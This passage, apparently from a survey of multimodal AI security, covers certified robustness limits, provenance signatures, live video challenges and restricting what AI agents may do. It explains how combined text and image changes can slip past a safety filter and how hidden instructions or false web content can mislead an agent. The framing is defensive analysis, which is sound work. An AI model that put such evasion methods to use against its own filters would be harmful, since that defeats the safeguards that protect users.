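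The zero at ten frames seems to reflect the number of samples rather than the quality of the model. The formula requires a lead of about 93 points, but even if all 100 samples gave the same answer, the cautious limit for *p*_A would be only about 91%, given RAVDESS's eight emotions. The older method's zero at eight frames has a similar cause. More samples would extend the guarantee slightly, but no number of samples would extend it to twelve altered elements in each modality, because *ρ* falls below one half there.

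The guarantee covers only small numbers of altered elements. Eight frames are 7% of the images but 0.01% of the sound, so replacing the speaker's voice far exceeds the limit, as does a typical adversarial perturbation, which changes nearly every pixel slightly. Wang and colleagues also tested the method on finding the road in driving scenes, but not on models that write their answers. According to Jain and colleagues, guarantees for whole systems that combine modalities, generate text and follow instructions remain largely out of reach.

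*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends such guarantees to an attacker who changes a limited number of words and also makes a limited change to the whole image. It proves that separate guarantees for text and image don't combine into a joint one. For example, suppose a safety filter flags a harmful request in 70% of randomised trials and blocks it if that share is above 50%. If the worst permitted change to the text lowers the share by 15 points, and so does the worst permitted change to the image, the filter still blocks the request after either change alone, because the share is 55%. Both changes together could lower it to 40%, and the request would get through.

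Delattre and colleagues also tried *MMCert*-style sampling on memes whose picture and text are each harmless alone but hateful together. It gave no guarantees, whatever share of the elements they kept. Small random fragments of a meme probably don't preserve the combination that makes it hateful.

### Finding a source the attacker doesn't control

If the attacker may control all the inputs that a system compares, the defender needs another source. For a car, this could be a roadside camera that someone else operates. Extra equipment helps only if the attacker can't deceive it in the same way. A second LiDAR wouldn't help, because it would measure the same altered traffic cone. A map made last month is unaffected by an attack this morning, but it also can't show a genuine cone that road workers have put out since.

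For a news post, outside evidence can come from earlier copies of the photograph, weather records or a reporter at the scene. The number of sources can mislead here too, because ten websites that repeat one agency's report are a single channel. If the agency is wrong, all ten will repeat the error.

Signed provenance is another option. C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, lets a camera or editing program attach a record of where a file came from and how it changed. The record includes a digital fingerprint of the content, and the camera or program signs the record with a secret key. If someone later changes the content without updating the record, the fingerprint no longer matches. To forge a valid record, an attacker has to obtain a trusted key or get a trusted device to sign false content.

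The signature shows who vouched for the file, not whether the scene was real. A camera pointed at a screen can produce a validly signed photograph of a fake. The signature also doesn't cover a caption added later, although a signed date can contradict a caption that gives a different year. A missing signature proves little, because many genuine files never had one and anyone can remove it by taking a screenshot.

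During a live video call, the person checking can set an unpredictable challenge, such as asking the caller to write down a random four-digit number and hold it up. A recording made in advance would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of showing the right number. The test depends on the attacker being unable to respond in time, so it becomes weaker as software gets better at altering live video convincingly. The question that exposed the false Ferrari executive was stronger because he didn't know the answer, and faster software wouldn't have supplied it. LiDARs that vary the timing of their pulses also rely on unpredictability.

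### Limiting what the system may do

When no independent source is available, or consulting one would take too long, the defender can limit the harm that a false input could cause. For example, an AI agent that reads web pages might be allowed to fill a shopping basket but not to pay. A page whose picture, text and code all show the same false price could still deceive the agent, but the agent couldn't spend the money.

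Sun, Chang and colleagues, in *The Security-Safety Continuum of Multimodal Foundation Models*, argue that such limits work better than attempts to make the model itself harder to fool. They borrow a formula for the amount of information that a noisy communication line can carry:

$$C=B\log_2\left(1+\frac{S}{N}\right)$$

In their version, *C* is the harm an attacker can cause, *S*/*N* is the strength of the attack relative to noise, and *B* is the range of actions open to the system. If *S*/*N* is 1,000, a defence that halves it lowers *C* by only 10%. The stronger the attack, the less a defender gains from weakening it slightly. Halving *B*, by contrast, halves *C*, and if *B* is zero, *C* is zero however strong the attack.

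The last point holds without the formula, since a system can't cause harm through an action it can't take. The other points depend on whether harm follows the formula. Sun and colleagues call their use of it an "interpretive abstraction", and their theorem assumes the relation rather than proving it. Harm also depends on which actions the system can still take. An agent that can only approve or reject a transfer conveys one bit of information per decision, but one wrong approval could empty an account.

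The meaning of *B* also changes within their argument. Under the theorem, a defender should reduce *B*. In their tables, however, safety filters increase it, because there *B* stands for the system's capacity for authorised activity. A filter could reduce harmful actions and allow more legitimate ones, but a single symbol can't represent both effects.

The experiments by Sun and colleagues support a narrower conclusion. Combining a safety filter with methods that clean up the image reduced the success of image-based jailbreaks to 2.5% or less. When an attacker altered image and text together to disrupt a search system, the best clean-up methods raised its accuracy from 6.6% to only about 50%. Sun and colleagues treat this contrast as evidence for system-level defences, but the two results come from different attacks on different tasks.

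Most of the other system-level defences they tested, which targeted malicious instructions hidden in text, also detected attacks rather than restricting what a system could do. One that used a language model as a filter stopped nearly all attacks but wrongly flagged 69% of legitimate inputs. The best, DataSentinel, detected every attack and wrongly flagged only 1% of legitimate inputs. Some detectors therefore worked much better than others, but these tests did not measure the benefit of restricting actions.

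Sun and colleagues also recommend dividing a system into compartments with few privileges, so that an attack that fools the image reader, for example, can't reach the payment system. As a last resort, the system shuts down when the share of harmful responses among its most recent high-risk requests reaches a limit. With a limit of 5% over 100 requests, the system would have to give five harmful responses, and detect that they were harmful, before it stopped. The shutdown therefore also depends on detection, and an attack that went unnoticed would never trigger it. An attacker who only wanted to disrupt the service could trigger it on purpose.

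Limits can also help when two inputs conflict and nobody can tell which is false. If a car's camera shows an empty road and its LiDAR shows an obstacle, slowing down is reasonable whichever is right. But a cautious response can also serve an attacker, who may project a false pedestrian to make the car brake. The designer has to decide whether braking for a false obstacle or failing to brake for a real one would do less damage at a given speed and in given traffic.

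A limit that must hold even when every input is false can't depend on those inputs. A shopping agent can't spend more than £50 if its owner sets that budget in advance and the payment system enforces it. If the agent instead works out a reasonable budget from the prices on the page, whoever wrote the page can raise that budget.
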